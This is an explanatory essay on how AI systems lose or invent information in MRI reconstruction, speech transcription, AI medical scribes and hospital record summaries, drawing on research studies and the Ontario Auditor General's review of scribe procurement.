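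The inserted features were probably too unlike real lesions. When the researchers retrained I-RIM on the radiologist's marked lesions instead, its average error in lesion areas at 4× fell by about 9%, but it became worse at preserving the artificial features. The single-coil data also made the task harder than it is in a hospital. In the 2019 contest, even the weakest multi-coil entry at 8× had a much higher SSIM than the best single-coil entry at 4×. The miss rates are therefore weak evidence of how often hospital scanners lose lesions, but they show that a network can erase a feature the scanner measured.

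### Accuracy against stability

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) examines lesions that partial data cannot reveal. The researchers take a detail from one scan, subtract the part that the measurements would register, and blend the rest into another scan. The altered scan gives almost the same measurements as the original. If the added detail still looks realistic, the partial data cannot show whether it is there.

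They tried this on single-coil brain scans at 8× acceleration. A cyst in the pineal gland still looked like a cyst after the subtraction, and a U-Net's reconstruction showed no sign of it. The measurements contained too little information about that cyst for retraining to have helped. A larger mass changed considerably after the subtraction, so the measurements did contain information about it. The method can also estimate the smallest worst-case error that any reconstruction software could achieve. If two realistic images fit the same data, any single reconstruction must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them.

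Between these extremes are lesions that leave a faint trace, and here accuracy comes at a price. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove that a network which accurately reconstructs two images with nearly identical measurements must be unstable. Suppose it reconstructs the healthy image x and the image with a lesion, x + d, each to within an error ε. Its two outputs must then differ by at least ‖d‖ − 2ε, although its inputs differ by only ‖Ad‖. It therefore magnifies some change in its input by a factor of at least

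L = (‖d‖ − 2ε) / ‖Ad‖.

If the lesion has size 10, its trace has size 0.1 and the error is 1, then L is 80. Noise that resembled the trace could make a lesion appear in a healthy patient's scan, or cancel a real one. A network that never magnified changes would avoid this problem, but its outputs with and without the lesion could differ by at most 0.1, so one of the two images would be wrong by at least 4.95, about half the lesion's size. Retraining a network to preserve faint features may therefore also make it more likely to produce false features from noise.

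Buğday and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, found imperceptible changes to fastMRI data that made two common networks produce false details. They conclude that ordinary noise could easily do the same. But they searched for changes that would cause errors, so their results are a worst case and do not show how often false details appear in a clinic. Gottschling and colleagues produced a false dark area with random noise, but only in one demonstration with one network.

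### Checking the lesion instead of the whole image

Researchers still seldom check whether reconstruction preserves lesions. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies. Only 18 reported both an image score and an assessment by human readers on the same data, and none used a numerical observer of the kind researchers applied to heart scans. The true counts could be higher, because the review relied mainly on titles, abstracts and index terms.

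Mai and colleagues also calculated that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres would change the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic form of the mean squared error, by about 0.03 decibels. The four leading multi-coil entries at 4× in 2019 spanned 0.19 decibels, so a network could erase the stroke and still rank near the top. The review gives no estimate of how often reconstruction erases a lesion.

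Scoring each lesion separately gives a more useful answer. *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (2026) did this for a related technique, in which software sharpens scans made in thick slices. Experts had marked 2,597 lesions by hand in scans of 29 people. With 5 mm slices, the main failure was the loss of small lesions, and invented ones were few at every size. The learned methods lost fewer small lesions than simple interpolation, which supports Knoll and colleagues' warning against blaming machine learning for every loss. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) compares images patch by patch, and found that a U-Net had lost a subtle part of a sulcus at only 3×.

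### Accelerated scans in hospitals

Hospitals have good reasons to use accelerated MRI. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) lists greater comfort, shorter waiting lists and less blurring from movement. Some patients cannot tolerate a full-length scan, so the alternative may be no image. UCLA Health (2025), a Californian hospital group, says appointment waits fell to about a quarter of their usual length at clinics that adopted AI reconstruction. One of its neuroradiologists was surprised to find the images sharper than conventional ones.

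The clinical comparisons are also fairly favourable at moderate acceleration. Calivá and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Recht and colleagues suggesting that radiologists could use knee images accelerated up to 4× interchangeably with ordinary ones, although opinions differed on some clinically relevant features. Lyo and colleagues also concluded that conventional and deep-learning images were functionally equivalent. Their raters scored image quality slightly above neutral, but agreed with one another so poorly that the study could have missed a modest difference.

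Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was as good as or better than that of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences (the separate sets of images that make up an MRI examination). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and some areas, including the hippocampus and brainstem, were less clearly defined. In two patients the artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other sequences from the same examination confirmed that there was no lesion. Checking other sequences works less well as a safeguard when a lesion has been erased, because a normal-looking image gives the radiologist no particular reason to check them.

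## Speech transcripts that leave out hesitations

When people speak, they say "um", repeat words, break off and start again, and pause to think. Linguists call these disfluencies. A verbatim transcript records them, while an "intended" transcript gives only what the speaker meant to say. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) gives an example in which the verbatim "I i [uh] li-like intended transcripts" becomes "I like intended transcripts".

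Automatic speech recognition usually produces transcripts close to the intended style, which leaves out disfluencies such as "um". This suits most readers, since someone checking what a meeting decided doesn't need them. But other readers use disfluencies as evidence. A speech therapist needs them to assess a stutter or aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Long pauses can be a sign of dementia. A lawyer or detective reading an interview may want to know whether the suspect hesitated before answering.

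### How a model learns to leave out "um"

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that many other products now build on. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Whisper learned to predict these transcripts as written. People who write subtitles and transcripts commonly leave out hesitations, so Whisper learned to omit them without being programmed to.

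A program trained on these transcripts can omit even more hesitations than the transcribers did. As a simplified example, suppose they wrote down one "um" in ten. When a speaker says "um", the prediction that best fits their transcripts gives "um" a probability of 10% and the next word 90%. A program that always picks the most probable word will then omit every "um", including those the transcribers would have written down.

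Wagner and colleagues tested this by training copies of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and intended transcripts. The copy trained on 10% verbatim transcripts had an F1 score of only 2 out of 100 for transcribing disfluencies. Copies trained on 15% to 85% verbatim transcripts sometimes wrote disfluencies down and sometimes dropped them, and users couldn't control which. When the researchers tagged each training example as verbatim or intended, the F1 was about 80 at every mixture, including 10%.

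*UMAI* (Kim, 2026) found a similar pattern inside Qwen3-ASR, a current model from Alibaba. Where a speaker had said "uh" or "um", the model's first choice was usually the word that followed, and the filler was usually its second or third. The filler ranked above the next word at 65% of these positions in layer 19 of 28, and at 29% in the last layer. In the terms used for MRI, these fillers are erased rather than unmeasured, because the model detects them and then leaves them out.

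### A score that hides the loss

Developers compare speech recognisers by word error rate (WER). They align the output with a reference transcript written by a person and count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. If the reference has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Before calculating this score for Whisper, Radford and colleagues passed both texts through a normaliser, a program that removes differences in style. For English, the third step listed in their paper's appendix deletes the words "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um".

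Suppose a suspect says, "I, um, locked the, uh, back door", and the recogniser drops both fillers.

| | Reference | Output | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalising | I um locked the uh back door | I locked the back door | 2/7 = 29% |
| After normalising | I locked the back door | I locked the back door | 0/5 = 0% |

The output gets a perfect score of 0% even though both hesitations are missing. A recogniser that kept them would get the same score, so the score gives developers no reason to prefer it. The first two steps delete anything in square brackets or parentheses, so if a transcriber had marked a pause as "[pause]", they would delete it from the reference too.

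The list does not include repetitions or false starts. If the suspect had said "I, um, I locked the, uh, back door", the tidy output would omit one of the six words in the normalised reference, giving a WER of 17%. The rules for other languages delete bracketed text but not fillers.

Radford and colleagues had a good reason for normalising. WER counts every difference from the reference as an error, including "you're" for "you are", and they wanted to count only words that the recogniser got wrong. Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and intended references for the same recordings in AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, and found that the two sets differed by 12.1%, although neither contained a mistake. They estimate that differences in style account for about 60% of Whisper's reported errors on AMI.

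Radford and colleagues also warned that their normaliser might favour Whisper, and they checked it against another team's. The two gave similar results on most datasets, and the exceptions came from contractions and numbers. But a score designed to ignore hesitations cannot show whether a transcript has kept them.

In *Learning to Hear Hesitation*, Kordt, Pekarek Rosin and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a small version of Whisper to mark disfluencies, using recordings of Malaysian students speaking English. They removed the markers before calculating WER and scored them separately. The method with the lowest WER, 9.64%, produced a model that wrote no markers. Three other methods taught the model to mark disfluencies fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.75 out of 1, but their WERs were all around 12%. A developer who looked only at WER would therefore have chosen the model that marked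 no disfluencies.

Many comparisons lack a separate score of this kind. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) point out in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that the Open ASR Leaderboard, a popular public ranking, reports only WER and speed. They add that WER gives every word the same weight. "I was home" and "I was not at home" each differ from "I was at home" by one word, so both have a WER of 25%.

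### How much current systems leave out

Qwen3-ASR transcribed only 6.6% of the "uh"s and "um"s in AMI meetings (201 of 3,067), and only 22.9% on a benchmark in which one person reads conversations aloud. Kim did not establish why the results differed, but spontaneous meetings are more like an interview or a consultation than the read-aloud conversations are.

*Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that only 7% of Whisper's transcripts contained any filler, in a dataset collected to study hesitancy. Users can prompt Whisper to keep more disfluencies, but *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that this often makes it invent words as well.

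Further training works better. *CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) retrained Whisper largely on verbatim transcripts of meetings and podcasts. This reduced the word error rate from 16.82% to 9.72% on AMI meetings and from 4.01% to 3.26% on TED talks, and barely changed accuracy on clean read speech. The AMI result may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the training data included other AMI meetings.

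In 2026, the same researchers compared several systems on nearly 5,000 English recordings of read conversation. They scored each system against both styles of reference without deleting fillers first.

| System | WER, verbatim reference | WER, intended reference | F1 for disfluencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (medium) | 10.9% | 14.2% | 12.0 |
| Canary-1B | 9.6% | 15.4% | 19.9 |
| CrisperWhisper | 6.4% | 20.5% | 73.2 |
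| AssemblyAI | 4.9% | 21.1% | 85.8 |
| Reverb | 5.2% | 11.5% | 86.3 |
| New model with style tags | 4.0% | 9.4% | 90.7 |

Whisper beats CrisperWhisper by about six percentage points on the intended references but loses by more than four on the verbatim ones, so which model looks more accurate depends on the reference. Most of Whisper's errors against the intended references were extra words, so its output isn't fully tidy. The last row is the researchers' own model, which they set to match the reference style in each test.

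Systems built for verbatim output still miss some kinds of disfluency. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, ran CrisperWhisper on five-minute recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. It correctly transcribed 93% of filled pauses ("uh" and "um") and 73–78% of repeated or interrupted phrases, but only 30–56% of repeated or broken-off words and parts of words. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output, and reading a transcript can influence what a listener hears.

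Kim used a program that read Qwen3-ASR's internal signals to raise the share of fillers recovered on AMI from 6.6% to 74.0%, but the same approach failed for repetitions and broken-off words. By the time the model writes the first piece of a broken-off word, it has already selected a complete word. For example, "prob-" becomes "probably", so a sentence the speaker abandoned appears to the reader to continue normally.

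Omissions can also be larger than a hesitation. Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches in the same 13 recordings that they could not make out. CrisperWhisper produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps. A human transcriber would normally write "[inaudible]" so the reader knows to go back to the recording.

When Whisper drops an "um", its timestamps can still show the time it took as a gap between one piece of text and the next. *Affective Marker Fusion* uses these gaps as a sign of hesitancy. *Reading between the Lines* (2026), which uses language models to assess dementia and depression from interviews, adds the length of each pause to Whisper's transcripts. But a gap doesn't show whether the speaker was silent, said "um" or started a word and gave up.

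### Effects on diagnosis

Disfluencies carry clinical information. Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which speech timing alone distinguished four types of aphasia with an F1 of 81.6. *Transcript-Free Lightweight Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) compared recordings of 88 people with Alzheimer's disease and 88 without, all describing the same picture. Those with the disease tended to pause for longer. But a difference between groups does not always allow reliable predictions about new speakers, as the study notes, so a doctor may lose less from a transcript without pauses than the group averages suggest.

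Automatic transcripts of patients' speech have other problems that may matter more. *WhisperD* (2025) found that Whisper turned the speech of people with dementia into grammatical sentences and sometimes produced nothing when a patient spoke quietly. A 2026 review, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Technology-Based Interventions in Aphasia Rehabilitation*, cites one study with a word error rate of about 37% for continuous speech by people with aphasia, so a therapist could not rely on the ordinary words either.

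There is little evidence that tidy transcripts harm diagnoses. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) argues that omissions and other transcription errors can distort the language patterns that software uses to detect the disease. None of these studies tested whether clinicians' diagnoses changed between verbatim and tidy transcripts of the same patients. A therapist who has just met the patient has also heard the hesitations in person. The risk seems greatest when only the transcript is available, as for a specialist reviewing a case remotely or a program screening transcripts in bulk.

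### How readers judge hesitations

Police in England and Wales must record interviews with suspects, but investigators and courts work largely from written transcripts, which lawyers may read aloud at trial. Tompkinson and Haworth (2024), in *The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts*, tested whether more detailed transcripts give readers a more accurate impression. They used two extracts from a mock interview conducted by a real police officer. Of 300 participants, some heard the audio, some read a plain transcript, and some read a detailed one that marked pauses, emphasis, overlapping speech, whispering and laughter.

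For the first extract, readers of the detailed transcript found the interviewee more nervous and less sincere than listeners did, while readers of the plain transcript largely agreed with the listeners. For the second extract, readers of the plain transcript found him more aggressive and defensive than listeners did, and the added detail corrected this. In both experiments, the format had no significant overall effect on whether participants thought he was telling the truth.

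The difference may arise because marking a short pause draws attention to something that listeners barely notice, while a long silence affects them too. In the participants' explanations for the first extract, 39 comments from readers of the detailed transcript mentioned pauses, compared with 7 from listeners. For the second extract, which contained silences of up to 7.9 seconds, the numbers were 37 and 34. It may therefore be best to mark only the pauses that stand out in the recording.

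Fillers can mislead readers in the same way, because readers tend to see doubt in an "um" that listeners tend to hear as a sign of thinking. *Um, er* (Collins, Leonard-Clarke and O'Mahoney, 2016) began with a physicist who had asked Collins to remove the "um"s from an interview because they made him look less certain than he was. The researchers had 28 people listen to one extract from the interview and read a verbatim transcript of another. All 28 rated the physicist as more certain when they heard him, with averages of 8.29 out of 10 for the audio and 3.64 for the transcript. Another four people read transcripts without the disfluencies, and their average was 6.75 for both versions. That result supports the physicist's request, although the group was very small.

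This is the best argument for tidy transcripts, along with their readability. Some legal researchers want them too. *LaCour!* (2023), a collection of hearings at the European Court of Human Rights, told its annotators not to add stutters or fillers to Whisper's text, because the transcripts were meant to help people follow the arguments. But even a verbatim transcript may mislead a detective checking whether a witness hesitated before naming someone. The recording is a better guide to both fillers and pauses.

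But police may not have time to go back to the audio. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried an AI tool for transcribing calls and then stopped using it, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). The study raises the concern that officers will not remember a conversation well enough to correct the transcript, and that checking it against the audio takes a very long time.

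The tagged model in the table can produce both a readable and a verbatim transcript from the same recording, so developers no longer have to choose one style for everybody. A court could have the readable version and a therapist the verbatim one. The model can also add disfluencies to an existing tidy transcript, but only with the audio. If an organisation deletes its recordings once the transcripts are ready, nobody can restore the hesitations.

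## Medical notes written from recorded consultations

AI scribes are meant to save doctors time by drafting their notes from recordings of consultations. Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, says scribes save doctors an average of about five hours of clerical work a week, according to CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel.

### From conversation to signed note

A microphone, often the one in the doctor's phone, records the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a structured note. Many notes follow the SOAP format, which has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), examination findings and test results (objective), the diagnosis (assessment) and the plan. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. After that, a colleague may have only the note to rely on.

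Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner, a medical news publication, that AI scribes miss examination findings that clinicians notice but don't say aloud. In the terms used for MRI, these findings are unmeasured, so a better language model could not recover them, but a camera might capture them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of simulated medication histories in which adding video removed almost all of the omissions that scribes made with audio alone.

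Speech recognition can lose more information. If a doctor asks about a penicillin allergy and the patient answers "mm-hm", a recogniser that omits such sounds loses the answer. Missing speech can also lead to a false statement in the note. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes, and in one consultation about chest pain the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. One scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

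The language model removes the most information. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), transcripts averaged 110 sentences and notes 29. Most of what the model removes is small talk and repetition, but some is clinical information. The largest group of errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues concerned allergies and medication. In one case the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a new prescription and nothing about allergies. Another scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis. When a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the resulting advice but didn't name the illness. The diagnosis was missing with both of that scribe's note templates, so the researchers suspect that the product's general format is the cause.

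Doctors can restore missing details when they sign off a note, and they are well placed to do so because they were in the room. It is unclear how often they do this. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Of the 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 143 (14.9%) exactly as the scribe wrote them. Some of those notes may have needed no changes. But average editing ranged from 1.9% of words for one doctor to 69.3% for another, a range that is hard to explain by differences between patients alone.

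After a doctor signs off on the note, there may be no recording to check it against. According to an abstract reproduced on the blog Ethics and Psychology (2025), the Permanente Medical Group, a large Californian practice, gave 10,000 doctors and staff access in 2023 to a scribe that does not keep the audio.

### The Ontario tests

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved AI scribes for doctors to buy. It sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and each sent back the notes its system produced. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, two organisations involved in the procurement, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

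The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, examined the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved systems, all of which had made mistakes. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six of them did so in both. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests.

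One of the statements the scribe invented was a negative finding, "no masses found", although the recordings contained no discussion of masses.

A chart in the same report shows six systems under "incomplete information", which matches the number that fell short in both tests. According to the text, 17 fell short in at least one. Someone who looked only at the chart would conclude that omission was the least common of the three problems, when by the figures in the text it was the most common.

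If the six systems are among the 17, as the wording implies, then 11 systems failed once and six failed twice, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) were incomplete. Two recordings are too few to show how often these systems would omit such details in ordinary practice, but the problem was not confined to a few poor products.

### How the systems passed

The procurement had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their systems met certain requirements, including generating comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators awarded up to 530 points, and a bidder needed 371 to pass.

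| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 405 |

No single criterion had a minimum score, so a system could get zero for accuracy and still pass. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy. A vendor with no presence in Ontario could score at most 530 − 159 = 371, so it would have needed full marks on everything else to pass.

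Vendors also produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but nobody from the procurement team watched the systems run. The Auditor General pointed out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. If any vendor did, its system was worse than the tests suggested.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It argued that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave them enough weight. This argument is not very persuasive for accuracy, because the mandatory stage relied on vendors' own declarations. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future AI procurements, though it cited security and privacy as the reason, not accuracy. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations.

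Approval of an AI scribe can affect how carefully doctors check its notes. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, two family doctors who use scribes write that physicians had been assured that approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions. A doctor who believes this has less reason to check a note for missing symptoms.

### The government's reply

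Crawford responded that the errors came from product testing and that doctors make the final decisions. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes him on the testing stage: "That's not actually in operational use with doctors".

He is right that the tests do not show what has ended up in patients' records. They are also old. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that they took place before the 20 scribes were recommended to doctors in 2024, and the products have probably improved since. But Supply Ontario approved these systems after its evaluators had seen the errors, so testing did not screen them out. The reply therefore depends mainly on doctors reviewing the notes.

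The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk, as long as procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. OntarioMD told doctors to check the notes, but none of the approved systems required doctors to confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed only to look into whether future systems could require this.

There is little evidence on how well clinicians catch errors when they review these notes, especially omissions. Taylor Anderson, a doctor who led an earlier study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on notes after clinicians had edited them. The UC Davis pilot recorded how many words doctors changed, but not whether the changes restored missing information.

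ClawdBytes (2026), a news site, reports that more than 5,000 Ontario doctors use the tools and that the health ministry told the broadcaster CBC it had received no reports of patient harm. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because if a note omits a symptom and a later doctor makes a poor decision as a result, nothing in the note would lead anyone to blame the scribe.

### Why omission rates differ

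Other studies report omission rates that look impossible to reconcile with Ontario's.

| Study | What it counted | What it compared the notes with | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in the transcript | The transcript | 3.45% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with at least one omission | The transcript, under a strict standard | 15.4% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with at least one omission | What the doctor would have written | 18% |
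| Auditor General of Ontario | Systems that failed at least one of two tests | The simulated recordings | 85% |

Much of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. Asgari and colleagues, who worked for a company developing a note-writing product, tested 18 set-ups, nearly all using GPT-4, on 25 mock consultations each. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%) as omitted. The percentage is low partly because the total includes greetings and other sentences that no doctor would want in a note.

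The same omissions average 3.8 per note. If they were scattered at random, about 98% of notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because omissions tend to cluster in the worst notes, but it would still be far above 3.45%.

The unit also affects how omissions compare with invented content. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47%. There were nine times as many omissions, but the omission rate of 3.45% is only a little over twice as high because it is calculated per transcript sentence, and a transcript has far more sentences than a note.

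The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that standard, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions, and the researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true of any one error, but there were more major omissions in total (286) than major hallucinations (84).

In the UC Davis pilot, 64 of 356 notes (18%) had an omission, but doctors rated the risk as serious in only seven, or 2% of all notes. A hospital could accurately report either rate, depending on whether it counted all omissions or only the serious ones. One of the most serious omissions was a CT scan the doctor had discussed, and a milder one was a dietary supplement.

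Fox and colleagues, whose company sells evaluation tools, measured how much the reviewer's standard matters. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and AI models then tried to refute each one in two further reviews. Under this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error of some kind.

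The researchers then had one of the models review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, two more times. The first time, they told it to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to. The second time, they told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Although the notes were identical, the share of errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

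Neither standard is obviously correct. Two clinicians judged 13 possible errors to be genuine, without knowing that the strict review had rejected all of them. This suggests that the strict standard misses many genuine errors. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they judged in these sessions, so they may have been inclined to agree that a flagged item was an error.

A strict standard for confirming errors excludes more suspected omissions than other suspected errors, because omissions take more judgement to confirm. The AI reviewers confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. This helps explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier studies that Fox and colleagues discuss.

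What reviewers compare a note against also determines what they can find. At UC Davis, doctors rated notes of their own consultations, typically about four hours later, without checking them against a recording. In the survey, they judged whether the draft left out anything they would have included. A symptom the patient mentioned but the doctor forgot would not count as an omission, although it might matter to the next doctor.

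Reviewers with a full transcript can catch a forgotten symptom, but they still have to decide where in the note to look for it. Fox and colleagues counted a fact as included if it appeared anywhere in the note. They examined 40 suspected omissions that the reviewers had rejected and found that ten were stated elsewhere in the note. A pharmacist who reads only the medication list would miss a drug mentioned only in the patient's history, so for that reader some of these ten were real omissions.

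The rates of 15.4% and 18% are close, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies used very different references and reviewers. Survey results are even harder to compare. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of two scribes by Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), clinicians reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". That answer cannot be converted into a rate, and it excludes any inaccuracies the clinicians missed.

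Some of the variation comes from how the system produces the note. Asgari and colleagues changed only that, keeping the model and the review method the same. When they had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing, the 25 notes contained 235 omissions, 47 of them major. The set-up with the fewest omissions had 54, none of them major. Its instructions required every note to state whether the patient has a drug allergy. The researchers refined and tested their instructions on the same collection of consultations, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

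### Comparison with notes written by clinicians

Doctors also leave things out of their notes. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of four omissions in notes written by people, about the same as the 3.8 in their own study. On that evidence, a scribe might omit no more than a doctor would, although the two studies used different reviewers.

A comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, was much less favourable to AI scribes. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit, and thoroughness was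 among the areas with the largest gaps.

For a visit about back pain, clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI scribes' notes averaged 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. The gaps were wider when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks, which suggests some of the loss happened before the language model received the transcript.

The study scored general quality and did not count omissions. The scale is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement between raters could easily produce a small difference, but it does not easily explain a gap of 23 points in one visit and lower scores in all five visits.

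The clinicians in this study wrote from recordings, outside their normal work. A doctor who writes up a full day of appointments from memory would probably leave out more. The study did not test what happens when that doctor corrects a scribe's draft instead.

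## Summaries of hospital records

A patient's record may contain hundreds of notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which doctors spent just over five minutes reviewing each chart. Hospitals have therefore started using language models to summarise the notes. A doctor reading a summary of other people's notes may never have met the patient, and so may be unable to check it from memory as they could an AI scribe's draft of their own consultation.

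### How often summaries omit something

At the University of California, San Diego, Kahl and colleagues tested a summarising tool built into Epic, a widely used electronic health record system. In August and September 2024, ten emergency and primary care doctors tried it on recent patients' records and commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and counted 71 positive remarks, 46 complaints about missing information and 5 about false information.

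One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes recorded it. Another left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although the patient had changed medication because of it. The doctor who noticed the second omission asked whether the model might be biased against reporting women's symptoms.

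The doctors commented on whatever they noticed, and nobody compared every summary with its source, so these counts are not error rates, and there were probably more omissions than the 46 the doctors mentioned. The doctors also gave the vendor a positive or negative rating for each summary, and some summaries with a positive rating had critical comments. A hospital that collected only the ratings would have missed those criticisms.

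Another 27 comments concerned the tool's length limit. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, for the notes and the summary together, so one summary covered just two notes. Newer models accept far longer inputs, so this cause of omissions should now be less common. But the limit doesn't explain the missing transplant assessment, because the model had received that note. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions happened because the tool gave the model the same instructions for every department, although emergency doctors and primary care doctors need different information.

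In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise one doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The median note was about 800 words long and the median summary 235. Two emergency medicine residents independently compared each summary with its note, section by section, and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a senior doctor.

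In one study, 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information, 42% contained invented content and 10% contradicted the source note. The prompt prohibited adding anything absent from the note but did not specify what the summary had to keep.

The reviewers described 64 omissions and 48 hallucinations in their comments. The most common omissions were abnormal examination findings, such as a cut or a heart murmur, followed by scans and X-rays. The summaries also left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose, a report of a suspicious injury and a patient's allergies. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations, GPT-4 filled in a blank left by software that removed personal details from the notes for research. A hospital's own records would not have these blanks, so hallucinations would probably be less common there.

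A senior emergency doctor scored each error for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, so most errors of either kind were minor. Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye. The most dangerous error was a hallucination, in which GPT-4 filled a blank with a probable stroke, though the patient had a migraine.

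Williams and colleagues ran the same test on the older GPT-3.5. Moving to GPT-4 reduced the share of summaries with invented content from 64% to 42%, and the share that contradicted the note from 36% to 10%. The share with omissions fell only from 50% to 47%, although GPT-4's summaries were much shorter, so it did better for its length.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that AI summaries at a Dutch hospital were slightly less complete than doctors' summaries. Clinicians compared 292 pairs without knowing which summaries a doctor had written. They scored the AI summaries 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, against 5 for the doctors' versions. The AI summaries were similarly correct and more concise. Both kinds scored 14 out of 15 overall, because the AI summaries' greater conciseness made up for their lower completeness.

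### Learning from past summaries

To find omissions automatically, software has to identify which parts of a record belong in the summary. It could use a language model to check every sentence, but this is expensive for a long record, and the model's choices may differ from a doctor's. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead used the hospital summaries that doctors have been writing for decades, each of which shows which parts of a record its author chose to include.

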